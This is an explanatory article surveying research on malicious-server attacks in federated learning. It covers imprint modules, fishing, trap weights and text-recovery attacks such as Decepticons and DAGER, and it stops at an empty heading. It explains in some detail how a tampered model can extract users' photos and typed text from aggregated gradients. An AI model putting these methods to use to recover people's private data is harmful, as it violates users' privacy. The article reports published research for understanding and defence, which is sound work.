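# Jonas Geiping and coauthors on malicious-server attacks in federated learning

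## What is federated learning, and why does its privacy depend on the server?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on many users' data without collecting that data in one place. Each user's device downloads the current model from a central server, uses its own data to compute how the model should change, and sends back only that change, called the model update. The photos, messages or medical records stay on the device. Technology companies and hospitals adopted the method largely for this reason, and many of its promoters described it as private by design.

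Jonas Geiping, Liam Fowl, Yuxin Wen and colleagues disputed this in three papers posted between October 2021 and February 2022. They showed that a server that tampers with the model before sending it out can recover users' images and text from the updates that come back, even from the sum of many updates. The attacks depend on what an update contains and which parts of the process the server controls.

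### Rounds, updates and secure aggregation

McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google coined the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). One of their examples is a phone keyboard that predicts the next word. The best training data for it is what people type, including passwords and private messages. In each round, the server picks a random sample of devices and sends them the model's parameters, the numbers (often millions of them) that determine what the model computes. Each device runs the model on its own text, measures the error of the predictions and computes an update to the parameters. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to devices with more data, applies the result to the model and starts the next round. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues write in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019)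 that training on phones typically involves 50 to 5,000 devices per round and takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

Updates come from gradients. A gradient is a list with one number per parameter, which tells how that parameter should change to reduce the error. A device usually computes it over a batch of data points and averages. In the simpler of two common schemes, fedSGD, the device returns one such gradient, and the server computes

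new parameters = old parameters − η × (weighted average of the users' gradients),

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. In fedAVG the device takes several steps by itself and returns the outcome. A phone with 100 examples, batches of 10 and five passes over its data takes 50 local steps before it sends anything. McMahan and colleagues introduced fedAVG to save communication, and it cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100.

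Phones are the standard case of cross-device federated learning, which may involve billions of devices, each probably taking part only once in a given task. Google trained models for its Gboard keyboard this way, and Apple did the same for its QuickType keyboard and for Siri. In cross-silo federated learning, the participants are a few institutions, typically between 2 and 100, such as hospitals that may not share patient records. The server can identify each hospital and query it in every round. A hospital's update averages over many records, but a phone has little data, so its privacy relies on its update being mixed with those of other phones. Google has since put a different design into production for Gboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how phones in this design upload encrypted data to protected server hardware and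 no longer compute gradients themselves.

If the server receives each phone's update separately, it can inspect each one before mixing them. McMahan and colleagues noted that for some simple text models, the non-zero entries of a gradient reveal exactly which words the user has entered. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, therefore designed a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Every pair of users agrees on a random number, which one user adds to their update and the other subtracts from theirs. Suppose that two users hold the updates 7 and 4, that they agree on 58, and that all arithmetic wraps around at 100. The first sends 65. The second sends 46, since 4 − 58 = −54, which wraps around to 46. Each message looks random to the server, but together they add up to 111, which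 wraps around to 11, the true sum. Real updates are long lists, and the users mask every entry. Further masks and backup shares of the secrets allow the server to finish the sum even if up to a third of the users drop out.

The protocol guarantees that the server learns only what it can infer from the sum. Bonawitz and colleagues considered servers that follow the protocol, servers that lie about who dropped out, and servers that can also read the memory of some users. They deferred arbitrarily malicious servers to a longer paper. The protocol does not check the model on which the users computed their updates. If someone's photo can be recovered from the sum, the server can obtain it even though the cryptography has worked as designed.

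### How a gradient gives away its input

How could a list of proposed parameter changes contain a photo? The simplest case is a linear layer, also known as a fully connected layer, one of the basic building blocks of neural networks. It takes a list of numbers x and returns y = Wx + b, where W is a table of weights and b a list of biases. Output i is therefore y_i = W_i · x + b_i, with W_i the i-th row of the table. Write L for the error and s_i = ∂L/∂y_i for the signal, meaning how strongly the error responds to output i. The chain rule then gives

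∂L/∂W_i = s_i · x  and  ∂L/∂b_i = s_i.

The gradient for a row of weights is the input x multiplied by that row's signal, and the gradient for the row's bias is the signal alone. The update contains both, so whoever receives it can recover x exactly by dividing the first by the second, as long as the signal is non-zero for at least one row.

If the input is x = (2, 5) and the signal is 0.3, the weight gradient is (0.6, 1.5) and the bias gradient is 0.3. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient returns the input, (2, 5). If the input were the pixels of a photo, the server would now have every pixel. Now suppose the batch also contains a second input, (4, 1), with a signal of 0.1.

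| | Weight gradient | Bias gradient | Weight gradient ÷ bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input (2, 5) alone | (0.6, 1.5) | 0.3 | (2, 5) |
| Input (4, 1) alone | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.1 | (4, 1) |
| Both together | (1.0, 1.6) | 0.4 | (2.5, 4.0) |

The server sees only the last row of the table, and its division gives (2.5, 4.0), a blend of three parts of the first input to one part of the second. Averaging the gradients instead of adding them gives the same result, since both gradients shrink by half. With a hundred photos in the batch, the blend is too blurred to make out any one photo, and secure aggregation enlarges the batch to the data of all participating users, so averaging looked like protection. It also does little harm to training. Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2021) point out in *Robbing the Fed* that raw data averaged to the same degree would be useless for training, while averaged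 updates still work.

Averaging does not always protect the inputs, though. If the second input in the example had a signal of 0 at this row, it would add nothing to either gradient, and division would return (2, 5) exactly. The same holds for a batch of thousands in which only one input has a non-zero signal at the row. This can happen in ordinary training, because many networks follow a linear layer with a ReLU, which replaces negative outputs with zero and so cuts off the signal of every input whose output was negative. In *All You Need Is Matplotlib*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues report that they could extract about 21 out of 100 photos perfectly from a single averaged gradient of an unmanipulated model whose first fully connected layer had 1,000 outputs. So averaging protects an input only where its signal overlaps with those of others, and the overlap depends on the weights and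 biases, which come from the server.

### What a passive server could do by 2021

Most image classifiers begin with convolutional layers, which slide small filters over the picture. Unlike with a linear layer, simple division does not recover the pixels from these, so attackers had to search for the picture, a problem known as gradient inversion. Geiping, Bauermeister and colleagues (2020), in *Inverting Gradients*, did this assuming an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but analyses every update it receives. Their attack starts from a random image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to bring the gradient it would produce closer to the gradient the user sent. They compared only the directions of the two gradients, arguing that the length mostly reflects how far training has progressed, while the direction carries the information about the picture. A penalty on differences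 between neighbouring pixels kept the result smooth.

The attack produced recognisable photos from the gradient of a trained network with 152 layers, which showed that depth alone does not hide the input. Two test photos of tench came out clearly, but one of a black swan hardly came out at all. When 100 small images were averaged into one gradient, most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but a few still showed the object, and nobody can tell beforehand whose images those will be. The same paper proved that the input to any fully connected layer can be recovered from the gradient of a single data point, whatever the rest of the network looks like, provided that some signal reaches the layer.

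Yin, Mallya and colleagues (2021), in *See through Gradients*, extended the search. They first used the last layer's gradient to work out which classes of object were in the batch, then ran several searches from different random starts and pulled them towards a common image. With batches of 48 photos, each 224 by 224 pixels, they could identify about 28% of the originals. An image counted as identified if its reconstruction was more similar to the original than to any other photo in the dataset, so a reconstruction could count without being a close copy. Fowl and colleagues call this measure "charitable", which seems fair. The figure comes from 240 test images, the label step assumes that no two images in a batch share a class, and the main experiments gave the attacker certain summary statistics of the batch along with the gradient. Each batch took 20,000 rounds of adjustment. Recovery also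 became worse as batches grew, and a defender in 2021 could reasonably conclude that averaging over a few hundred data points was enough protection against a server that only observed the gradients.

### When the server is malicious

The honest-but-curious assumption is that the server only watches. Fowl and colleagues consider this "contrived" when the server itself wants the data, because it can simply change its behaviour. They assume a malicious server, which also alters the model it sends out in order to extract data. This server cannot run other code on the user's device or order the device to send raw data, and it must otherwise follow the protocol.

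An appendix to *Inverting Gradients* had already listed two ways a server might act dishonestly, and the later papers explore both. The server can modify the model's architecture, for instance by placing a linear layer in front so that the division above applies directly to the pixels. Or it can keep the architecture and send malicious parameters, changing only the numbers inside the model. As a simple example of the second, Geiping and colleagues suggested swapping two rows in the last layer so that the model confuses two classes. A well-trained model makes small errors and therefore produces small gradients, but the swapped model is badly wrong about the user's picture, which produces a larger gradient that is easier to invert.

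Malicious changes to the architecture are easier to catch than malicious changes to the parameters. A developer fixes the architecture before an application ships, and the phone's software could compare it with a list of approved designs. Parameters are supposed to change in every round, and users have no correct version to compare them with. In *Fishing for User Data in Large-Batch Federated Learning via Gradient Magnification* (2022), Wen, Geiping and colleagues therefore argue that users should treat whatever the server sends as untrusted. Daly and colleagues at Google write that, with the company's older system, phone owners could with substantial effort inspect the software on the device but could not verify what ran on the server. McMahan and colleagues conceded in their original proposal for federated learning that "some trust of the server" was still necessary.

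The attacker may also be someone other than the server's original owner. In *Decepticons*, Fowl, Geiping and colleagues (2022) mention a disgruntled employee, an intruder, someone who intercepts the traffic, and a company that buys an app whose previous owner the users trusted. Such an attack needs only one round. The server can send uncorrupted models for months, send a corrupted one once to one group of users, and then return to uncorrupted ones, which soon overwrite the evidence.

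Geiping and his coauthors assume that the device runs vetted code and that the server can change only the model. This rules out the case where a company that writes the phone's software uses it to copy the data directly. Their argument is therefore strongest when one party controls the device and another supplies the model, as when an outside developer trains a model through a federated learning service built into the phone. When one company does both, users have to trust it anyway, but the attacks would make its theft look like ordinary training traffic.

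Geiping had moved from the University of Siegen, where *Inverting Gradients* originated, to the University of Maryland by the time of the three papers. Geiping is now a principal investigator at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and leads a research group there jointly with the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. *Robbing the Fed*, posted in October 2021, lists Fowl and Geiping as equal first authors in alphabetical order. Its attack modifies the model's architecture by adding a small module that copies images into the update. *Decepticons* followed in January 2022 with the same two equal first authors, listed in random order. Its attack recovers text from language models using only malicious parameters. *Fishing for User Data*, from February 2022, has Wen, Geiping and Fowl as equal first authors. It recovers images, also using only malicious parameters, and describes the architecture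 changes in earlier attacks, including the one in *Robbing the Fed*, as unrealistic.

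## How can a server extract one person's image from a large batch?

A row of a linear layer reveals an image exactly if no other image in the batch sends a signal through that row. This happens by chance in an ordinary network, but in *Robbing the Fed*, Fowl and colleagues cause it deliberately by adding a small block, the imprint module, which sorts the images in a batch by a simple measurement. The server can then recover every image that has no close neighbour in that ordering.

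### The imprint module

The module is a linear layer followed by a ReLU. All its rows have the same weights and compute the same quantity h(x) from an image x, for example its average brightness. Only the biases differ. Row i outputs

ReLU(h(x) − c_i),

where the thresholds c_1 < c_2 < c_3 … rise from row to row. An image brighter than c_i contributes to the gradient of row i, and a darker one contributes nothing. The gradient of row i is therefore a sum over all images above its threshold. The gradient of the next row is the same sum without the images that lie between the two thresholds, so subtracting it leaves only those images. If a single image x lies between c_i and c_{i+1}, then

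x = (∂L/∂W_i − ∂L/∂W_{i+1}) ÷ (∂L/∂b_i − ∂L/∂b_{i+1}).

The other images cancel only if each sends the same signal through every row it activates. This condition holds if the next layer treats all the rows alike, for instance by averaging them.

The two inputs from the earlier example show the effect. Input (2, 5) has a signal of 0.3 and an average of 3.5, and input (4, 1) has a signal of 0.1 and an average of 2.5. Three rows have thresholds of 2, 3 and 4.

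| Threshold | Inputs above it | Weight gradient | Bias gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | (2, 5) and (4, 1) | (1.0, 1.6) | 0.4 |
| 3 | (2, 5) | (0.6, 1.5) | 0.3 |
| 4 | none | (0, 0) | 0 |

Subtracting the second row from the first leaves (0.4, 0.1) and 0.1, and dividing the pair by 0.1 gives (4, 1). Doing the same with the second and third rows gives (2, 5).

The subtraction works equally well on the sum from secure aggregation, but the server then can't tell whose image it has recovered unless the image itself reveals this.

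The thresholds work best when they spread the images evenly, so the server needs a rough idea of how brightness varies among the users' photos. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, objected that a real server may not know this. The objection seems weak for everyday photos, because Fowl and colleagues could estimate the distribution of brightness closely from 0.1% of ImageNet, a standard collection of photos in 1,000 classes. The objection is stronger for kinds of data the server has never seen.

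### The odds of being alone in a bin

A bin is the gap between two neighbouring thresholds. If each image in a batch of n is equally likely to land in any of k bins, the probability that the other n − 1 images all miss a given image's bin is (1 − 1/k)^(n−1). For 64 images and 128 bins, this is (127/128)^63, or about 0.61, so the server can copy an average of about 39 of the 64 images exactly.

Fowl and colleagues state lower odds in their Proposition 1 because their proof wrongly treats all the ways of distributing n images over k bins as equally likely. With two images and two bins, there are three arrangements: both images in the first bin, both in the second, or one in each. The proof gives each a probability of one third. But if the images land independently, they end up in separate bins half the time, because either image can be the one in the first bin. The proposition therefore understates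 how well the attack works, giving about 50% recovery for 64 images and 156 bins, where independent draws give 67%.

An experiment by another group supports the higher figure. In *The Resource Problem of Using Linear Layer Leakage Attack in Federated Learning*, Zhao, Elkordy and colleagues (2023) ran the attack on the combined update of 100 users with 64 small images each. Using four bins per image, they recovered 77.2% of the images.

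| Case | Proposition 1 | Independent draws | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 images, 156 bins | 50% | 67% | – |
| 6,400 images, 25,600 bins | 64% | 78% | 77% (Zhao and colleagues) |
| One bin sized to catch one image on average | 25% | 37% | – |

The success rate depends only on the ratio of bins to images, but the number of weights grows with the number of bins, because each row needs one weight per pixel value. For a photo of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, that is about 150,000 weights per row, so 128 rows hold more weights than ResNet-18, a common image classifier with nearly 12 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues calculated that an attack on 1,000 users with 64 small images each would add 6 gigabytes to the model. They cut this to about 18 megabytes by giving each user a separate part of the module to fill and leaving the rest at zero. This reduces the download and the computation,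 but each user must still upload a full-size update because the masks of secure aggregation turn the zeros into random numbers.

To extract a single image, a server needs only one narrow bin, and so only two rows. Fowl and colleagues call this the one-shot attack. If the bin is wide enough to catch one of n images on average, the chance that it catches exactly one is (1 − 1/n)^(n−1), which approaches 1/e, about 37%, as the batch grows. Fowl and colleagues claim one success in every four batches, which again follows from the equal-arrangements assumption.

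### What the module recovered from ImageNet photos

In their main experiment, Fowl and colleagues placed a module with 128 bins in front of a ResNet-18 and computed one gradient over 64 ImageNet photos. They measured quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which for pixel values between 0 and 1 is

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(mean squared error),

in decibels. At 20 decibels a pixel is typically off by a tenth of the brightness range, and every further 20 decibels divide the error by ten. The reconstructions averaged 75.75 decibels. The best result that Fowl and colleagues cite for a passive attack is 12.93, for a batch of only eight.

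The average score overstates the attack's success, as Geiping and coauthors acknowledge. A perfect copy can score above 150 decibels, while a failed reconstruction cannot score below zero, so the successes dominate the average. The mean squared error over the same batch was 0.0183, which on its own would correspond to about 17 decibels. The batch is better described as mostly near-perfect copies with some failures.

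The share of identified images is more informative. Fowl and colleagues used a stricter version of Yin and colleagues' measure, comparing the images pixel by pixel. The server identified 42 of the 64 photos (65.6%). Geiping's 2020 attack, run on the same photos with an unmodified network, identified four (6.25%). The count of 42 is slightly higher than the 39 exact copies expected from the odds, but a blend of two photos can still count as identified, and one batch is a small sample. Measuring a wave pattern across the image instead of its brightness raised the share to 79.7%.

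For the one-shot attack, the researchers averaged the gradients of 16,384 photos and recovered one of them, of a minibus, to the precision of the computer's arithmetic. The number plate was legible, and they blanked it out for publication. This is a single demonstration, and the server cannot choose whose photo it will get. Still, it refutes the idea that a large enough batch is safe.

When a user takes several local training steps, as in fedAVG, the rows change a little after each step, so the sums in neighbouring rows no longer cancel. Fowl and colleagues solved this by replacing the ReLU with a function that is flat both below and above a narrow range. Each row then receives a signal only from images inside its own bin, so the server can divide without subtracting first. When a user processed the 64 photos in eight steps of eight, the server identified 70.3% of them. The copies were less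 exact, with an average PSNR of 32.65, and some photos appeared twice because the bins had drifted.

### Fishing with the final layer

The imprint module needs a linear layer that takes in whole images, and most image classifiers have none. In *Fishing for User Data*, Wen and colleagues therefore keep the architecture unchanged and modify only the parameters of the final layer, which every classifier has. These changes suppress the gradients of all images but one. The remaining gradient is close to that of a single image, which older inversion attacks can reconstruct.

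The final layer receives a list of features that the rest of the network has computed from the image. It gives each class a score and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The usual training error is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The signal at the score of some class c is then

p_c − 1 for an image of class c, and p_c for an image of any other class.

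Suppose the server wants a goldfish photo. In the first step, class fishing, it alters the final layer so that the model assigns goldfish a very low probability whatever the picture shows, and the scores for all other classes no longer depend on the picture. If the goldfish probability, p_c, is 0.001 for every picture, a goldfish photo produces a signal of −0.999 and any other photo a signal of 0.001, so the goldfish photo counts 999 times as much. Wen and colleagues prove that the server can make the contribution of the other classes arbitrarily small.

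This is enough when the batch contains one goldfish photo. If it contains several, the server adds feature fishing. It picks one feature f_j and sets the goldfish score to β(f_j − θ), with a large β and a threshold θ, while keeping all other scores at zero. For goldfish photos above the threshold, the model gives the goldfish class a probability p_c near 1, so their signal p_c − 1 is near zero. For those below it, p_c is near zero and the signal is near −1. If exactly one goldfish photo is below the threshold, almost all of the gradient comes from that photo.

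Photos of other classes must also fall below the threshold, because the model would misclassify any above it as goldfish, and those photos would produce strong signals too. Wen and colleagues found that suitable features arise naturally in later rounds of training, which suggests that a barely trained model is harder to attack this way.

In the cross-device case the server may contact each phone only once, so it uses other users' updates to decide where to place the cut. Dividing the final layer's weight gradient by its bias gradient gives the average features of a user's goldfish images, and the averages from many users show how a feature is distributed. The server then sets the cut so that it should catch one image per update. Wen and colleagues tried this on 100 further users with ten images each, all of the same class. The cut caught exactly one image in 39% of cases, none in 35%, two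 in 18% and three or more in 8%. If each image independently had a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the figures would be 39%, 35%, 19% and 7%, so the server had placed its cut almost ideally. It cannot do much better in one attempt, because the number of images caught still depends on chance.

In the cross-silo case, the server can search for the cut over several rounds with the same hospital. It starts at the average feature value, uses the next update to learn the average feature value of the images below the cut, and moves the cut there. Each query removes about half of the remaining images. Even with all 256 images in the same class, isolating one took about eight queries on average, which matches log₂ 256 = 8. The search relies on the hospital using the same images each time.

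The recovered pictures are approximations. With Geiping's 2020 method as the second stage and a ResNet-18, the best reconstruction in a batch of 50 had an average PSNR of 17.6 decibels after alignment with the original, against 14.6 without fishing. Wen and colleagues obtained a larger gain with APRIL, an attack on vision transformers, which are image models that process a picture as a sequence of patches. APRIL solves equations for the image directly, but on its own it fails when a batch contains more than one image. At a batch size of 256, it scored 8.4 alone and 21.5 with fishing, close to the 23.3 it reached on a single image. A score of 21.5 means a typical pixel error of about 8% of the brightness range. These scores come from a modified transformer, because APRIL requires removing two components from the first block.

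Fishing also works only for tasks that amount to classification, because it relies on wrong answers producing strong signals. It does not threaten all users equally. With n images, the cut reaches the one with the most extreme feature value first, after about log n queries, while an image in the middle of the distribution takes about n log n. Wen and colleagues warn that the exposed outliers may come from under-represented groups, a concern they believe was new to work on privacy attacks. They measured the number of queries, not whose images came out first, so the link to social groups is plausible but untested. The imprint module, by contrast, gives every image about the same chance of exposure because its bins are equally likely.

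### Rival attacks and the hyperplane search

Two other groups published malicious-server attacks within weeks of *Robbing the Fed*. In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) also recovered images from a linear layer followed by a ReLU, but they gave each row different random weights. The negative weights slightly outweigh the positive ones, so most images produce a negative output, which the ReLU blocks, and with luck one image gets through. With 1,000 rows, they recovered exactly 45.7% of the images in a batch of 100 ImageNet photos, about twice the share that leaks without manipulation. In their own comparison, the imprint module matched this with only about 150 bins.

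These "trap weights" also work poorly with aggregation. When Boenisch and colleagues averaged the gradients from 20 batches of 100 handwritten digits, recovery fell from 54% to 2%. They concluded that the server has to extract the data before averaging, which secure aggregation is meant to prevent.

Pasquini and colleagues attack secure aggregation by sending different models to different users in the same round. Everyone except the target receives parameters that make the ReLUs output zero for any input, so their gradients are zero. The sum of all updates then equals the target's update, however many users take part. The server still needs a second attack to extract a single image from that update, but it knows whose data it has, which it cannot learn with the imprint module.

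In *Cutting Through Privacy*, Diana, Nusser and colleagues (2025) explain why trap weights do worse as batches grow. A row with a ReLU divides the space of possible inputs with a flat boundary, or hyperplane, and isolates an input only if that boundary separates it from all others in the batch. This is possible only for inputs at the corners of the smallest convex shape that encloses the batch, and the share of inputs at corners shrinks as the batch grows. For random points in a disc, the number of corners grows only as the cube root of the number of points. An input in the interior can still lie alone between two parallel hyperplanes, which in effect form a bin.

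Their own attack uses such pairs but does not require the distribution of the data in advance. The server spaces its thresholds evenly over the possible range, checks which gaps contain data, and divides those gaps further in the next round. With 1,000 rows, the attack recovered entire batches of ImageNet photos after ten rounds, and nearly all of 4,096 records of smartphone sensor readings after 50. Trap weights recovered about 2% of those records in the same number of rounds.

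The improvement requires each user to compute a single gradient over the same full dataset in every round, which a hospital might do but a phone that takes part once cannot. After only one round, the attack recovered less than 2% of the large batches, and trap weights did better on small batches of photos. Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) add in *No More Guessing* that the 2025 method cannot distinguish a gap that holds one input from a gap that holds several, so it returns a false record when two inputs lie too close together. A person would usually notice the blend in a photo, but a false row in a table of incomes looks the same as a real one. Their new version includes an algebraic test that certifies when a gap contains exactly one record.

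## How can a server recover text from a language model's update?

The language models in phone keyboards train on text, which neural networks handle differently from photos. A language model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, called an embedding, and adds a second list that depends only on the token's position in the sequence. The network, called a transformer, then passes the result through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention layer mixes information from other tokens in the sequence into each token's embedding, and two feed-forward layers then process each token separately.

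For some years, text seemed safer than photos. The layers that hold a transformer's parameters act on one token at a time, so their gradients average over all tokens in the sequence, often 512 of them. To a passive attacker, this resembles a batch of 512 images, and the best attacks on photos struggled with 48. Only the operation at the core of attention compares tokens across the sequence, and it has no parameters, so it produces no gradient of its own. By 2021, passive attacks had recovered only single sequences of fewer than 25 tokens.

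But text also has a weakness that photos lack, as Fowl and colleagues point out in *Decepticons*. Each token must come from a known vocabulary and occupy one of a limited number of known positions, whereas a pixel can take any value. An attacker with a rough estimate of a token's embedding can therefore look for the closest entry in the embedding table and, if the match is right, recover the token exactly.

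*Robbing the Fed* had already tested the imprint module on text, recovering 110 of 128 sentences, but that attack needed a modified architecture. *Decepticons* works on a standard transformer.

### From word counts to sentences

In many models, the non-zero rows of the embedding table's gradient reveal which tokens the user typed, even if the server hasn't tampered with anything. Fowl and colleagues show that the update also reveals how often each token occurs. Predicting the next word is classification with one class per token, so, as in fishing, the signal is p − 1 for the correct token and p for any other. In an untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000, p is close to zero. The signals for a token therefore add up to roughly minus the number of times it occurs, and if the final layer has biases, their gradients contain these sums. The resulting counts were more than 99% accurate.

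GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has no such biases and uses the same table for input and output, so every row of the gradient is non-zero. The rows for tokens in the text can still be distinguished by their size, and a simple cut-off identified 93.1% of 13,824 tokens correctly.

A list of words from many users reveals little by itself, because there are so many ways to order them. To find the order, the server turns the first of the two feed-forward layers in each block into a set of bins like those of the imprint module, but recovers single embeddings from them instead of photos. The server can set the bins' thresholds using public text, since the measurements for Wikipedia articles and for Shakespeare had almost the same distribution.

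Each copied embedding is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding, and the server knows the tables for both. It finds the position that fits best, subtracts its embedding, and compares the remainder with the embeddings of the tokens it has already identified. Normalisation inside the network distorts the numbers somewhat, but the server only needs them to be close enough to identify the right entry.

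If the update covers several sentences, the server now has several first words, several second words and so on, but doesn't know which belong together. The server therefore also alters the attention layer in the first block so that every token draws only on the first token of its sentence. The layer copies a small part of that first token's embedding into a few reserved entries of every other embedding in the sentence. All tokens of a sentence then carry the same mark, which lets the server group them. Adding up the gradients of many users does not remove the marks, because each phone computes attention separately for each sentence before the gradients are summed.

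Suppose that one user has typed "Call Anna tonight" and another "Rent is overdue".

| Part of the model used | What the server learns | Possible pairs of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding table, unaltered | Anna, Call, is, overdue, Rent, tonight | 360 |
| Altered feed-forward layers | First: Call, Rent. Second: Anna, is. Third: tonight, overdue | 4 |
| Altered attention | Marked "Call": Call Anna tonight. Marked "Rent": Rent is overdue | 1 |

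As with the imprint module, the marks do not reveal whose data the server has, because they group words by sentence and not by user. Two sentences that begin with the same token would also receive the same mark, which could hinder the attack when messages start with "I".

### How much text the attack recovered

Fowl and colleagues tested the attack on three models: a three-layer transformer with 11 million parameters, BERT-Base with 110 million, and the smallest GPT-2 with 124 million. They treated each Wikipedia article as a separate user and averaged the results over 100 users. They counted a token as recovered only if it was the right token in the right position, a stricter measure than earlier work had used.

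The attack placed over 90% of tokens correctly with GPT-2 and a single sequence of more than 1,000 tokens. When the update combined data from more than 100 users with 32 tokens each, the attack identified almost all the tokens and put over half of them in their exact positions. For comparison, the researchers ran TAG, a passive attack from 2021 that searches for a text whose gradient matches the user's. On the three-layer model, TAG's accuracy dropped below 20% almost immediately as sequences became longer, and soon approached zero.

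The mistakes become more frequent as the number of tokens grows, because more embeddings share a bin and blend. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 blocks with 3,072 rows each in the altered layers, for 36,864 bins in total. If embeddings land in them at random, about 97% of 1,000 tokens would be alone in their bin, but only 85% of 6,000. Fowl and colleagues recovered 84% of a 6,000-token article. Collisions cannot be the only source of error, though, because nearly 99% of the tokens in a single 512-token sequence should be alone, and the measured accuracy was 93.4%.

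In one test with 16 sequences of 512 tokens, the server recovered an article's opening, "Ancient Egyptian deities are the gods and goddesses worshipped in ancient Egypt", as "Ancient Egyptian deities are the gods and goddess hours thoughts in ancient final". A reader could tell what the article is about, but a similar error in a phone number would make the number useless. The errors are spread unevenly, so the server can recover some sentences well even from very large updates.

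All these results assume that dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network, is off. In standard software, the server can switch it off remotely. With dropout on, accuracy for the 512-token sequence fell from 93.4% to 81.3%. The main experiments also used the ReLU, while GPT-2 and BERT normally use a smoother function that lets some signal through below the threshold. With that function, enlarging the measurements brought the results close to those with the ReLU.

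A more important limit is that the experiments cover only fedSGD, not fedAVG. Fowl and colleagues reply that the server usually also sets the learning rate on the phones. If the server chooses a tiny one, the model barely changes between local steps, which then add up to roughly one gradient. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The models were also small even for their time, but size probably helps the attacker, since a larger transformer has more rows and therefore more bins.

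### Searching for chosen phrases

*Decepticons* tries to recover all the text, so it spreads the available bins over material that mostly has no value to an attacker. *Panning for Gold in Federated Learning* (Chu, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) targets only sequences that contain a chosen phrase, such as "my credit card number is". The server again changes only parameters, but now the transformer filters out the other sequences and writes the matching ones into the gradient. Fowl is also a coauthor of the paper, which appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

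The approach is the text version of fishing for images. Attacks that capture every sequence fail once an update combines enough text, but this one filters out most of the text that would otherwise take up space. Chu and colleagues report that the attack extracts the targeted sequences even under extremely large-scale aggregation. Adding more users then protects an individual only to the extent that the filter lets the wrong sequences through or several users have typed the same phrase. The server must guess how people introduce the information it is targeting, which is easy for card numbers but harder for something like a confession.

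### Recovery without tampering

Passive attacks on text have improved a great deal since TAG. In *Recovering Private Text in Federated Learning of Language Models*, Gupta, Huang and colleagues (2022) read the set of words from the gradient and then used a language model to arrange them. They recovered text from batches of up to 128 sentences. The word order came partly from the update and partly from what is likely in the language.

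Petrov, Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *DAGER*, recovered whole batches exactly. Their attack works because the gradients of an attention layer are combinations of the embeddings that entered it. If the batch contains fewer tokens than an embedding has entries, these combinations cover only a small part of the space of possible embeddings. The embeddings of the batch's tokens lie in that part, and those of other tokens almost certainly do not, so the server can identify the batch's tokens by testing the whole vocabulary. An embedding has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in Meta's LLaMa-2 7B. The table gives the overlap in single words between the original and recovered text (ROUGE-1, where 100 is perfect) for sentences from film reviews.

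| Sentences in the batch | GPT-2 | LLaMa-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 32 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| 64 | 2.8 | 97.9 |
| 128 | 0.0 | 99.7 |

The attack recovers almost nothing from GPT-2 once the batch exceeds that model's limit, but it still recovers nearly everything from the larger model at 128 sentences. It also works after several local training steps. After ten passes over 16 sentences in batches of four, GPT-2's update still yielded a score of 95.4. The attack works less well on BERT, where each token's embedding depends on the words after it as well as those before, so the server cannot build up a sentence one token at a time. With eight sentences, BERT's scores ranged from 37 to 74 depending on the dataset.

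For a while, then, a server could recover more tokens than an embedding has entries only by tampering with the model, as in *Decepticons*. Two papers from 2026 weaken this limit. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) generates many candidate sentences and selects a small set whose combined gradients best match the observed one. On batches of 16 film reviews of up to 512 tokens each, with the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J, it scored 76.4 on ROUGE-L, which takes word order into account, while *DAGER* scored 31.6. *SOMP* still recovered some meaningful text at a batch size of 128.

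In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) subtract the gradient of each sentence they have recovered from the total, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find. With up to four times as many tokens as an embedding has entries, they recovered up to 80.2% of sentences exactly and returned no false ones. Their attacker is another participant rather than the server, and works out the average gradient by comparing two successive versions of the shared model. A server behind secure aggregation receives the same information, so the attack should work at least as well for a server. The attack has so far been shown only where each participant contributes a single gradient, and a round with thousands of phones could contain far more text.

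*DAGER* is also sensitive to small numerical errors. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) replace *DAGER*'s yes-or-no test for each token with a gradual search for embeddings that lie as close as possible to the slice. They attacked Gemma-3-4B, a Google model with four billion parameters, using sequences of 16 tokens and adding random noise to every entry of the gradient. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 reduced *DAGER*'s score to zero, while *TIGER* still reached a ROUGE-1 score of 97.4 on a single sequence and 83.9 on a batch of eight. With a hundred times as much noise, its scores fell to 71.1 and 19.4.

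Whether this shows that noise is a poor defence depends on how much noise training can tolerate. In a separate test, Kalikman and colleagues found that Gemma's accuracy after fine-tuning hardly fell until the noise exceeded 0.01, ten times the highest level at which they ran the attack. A defender could therefore have added considerably more noise with little loss of accuracy. On EmbeddingGemma-300M, a smaller model that, like BERT, processes text in both directions, *TIGER* scored 60.3 with 16 sequences and no noise, but even the lowest noise level cut this to 22.3.

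### Malicious servers and LoRA fine-tuning

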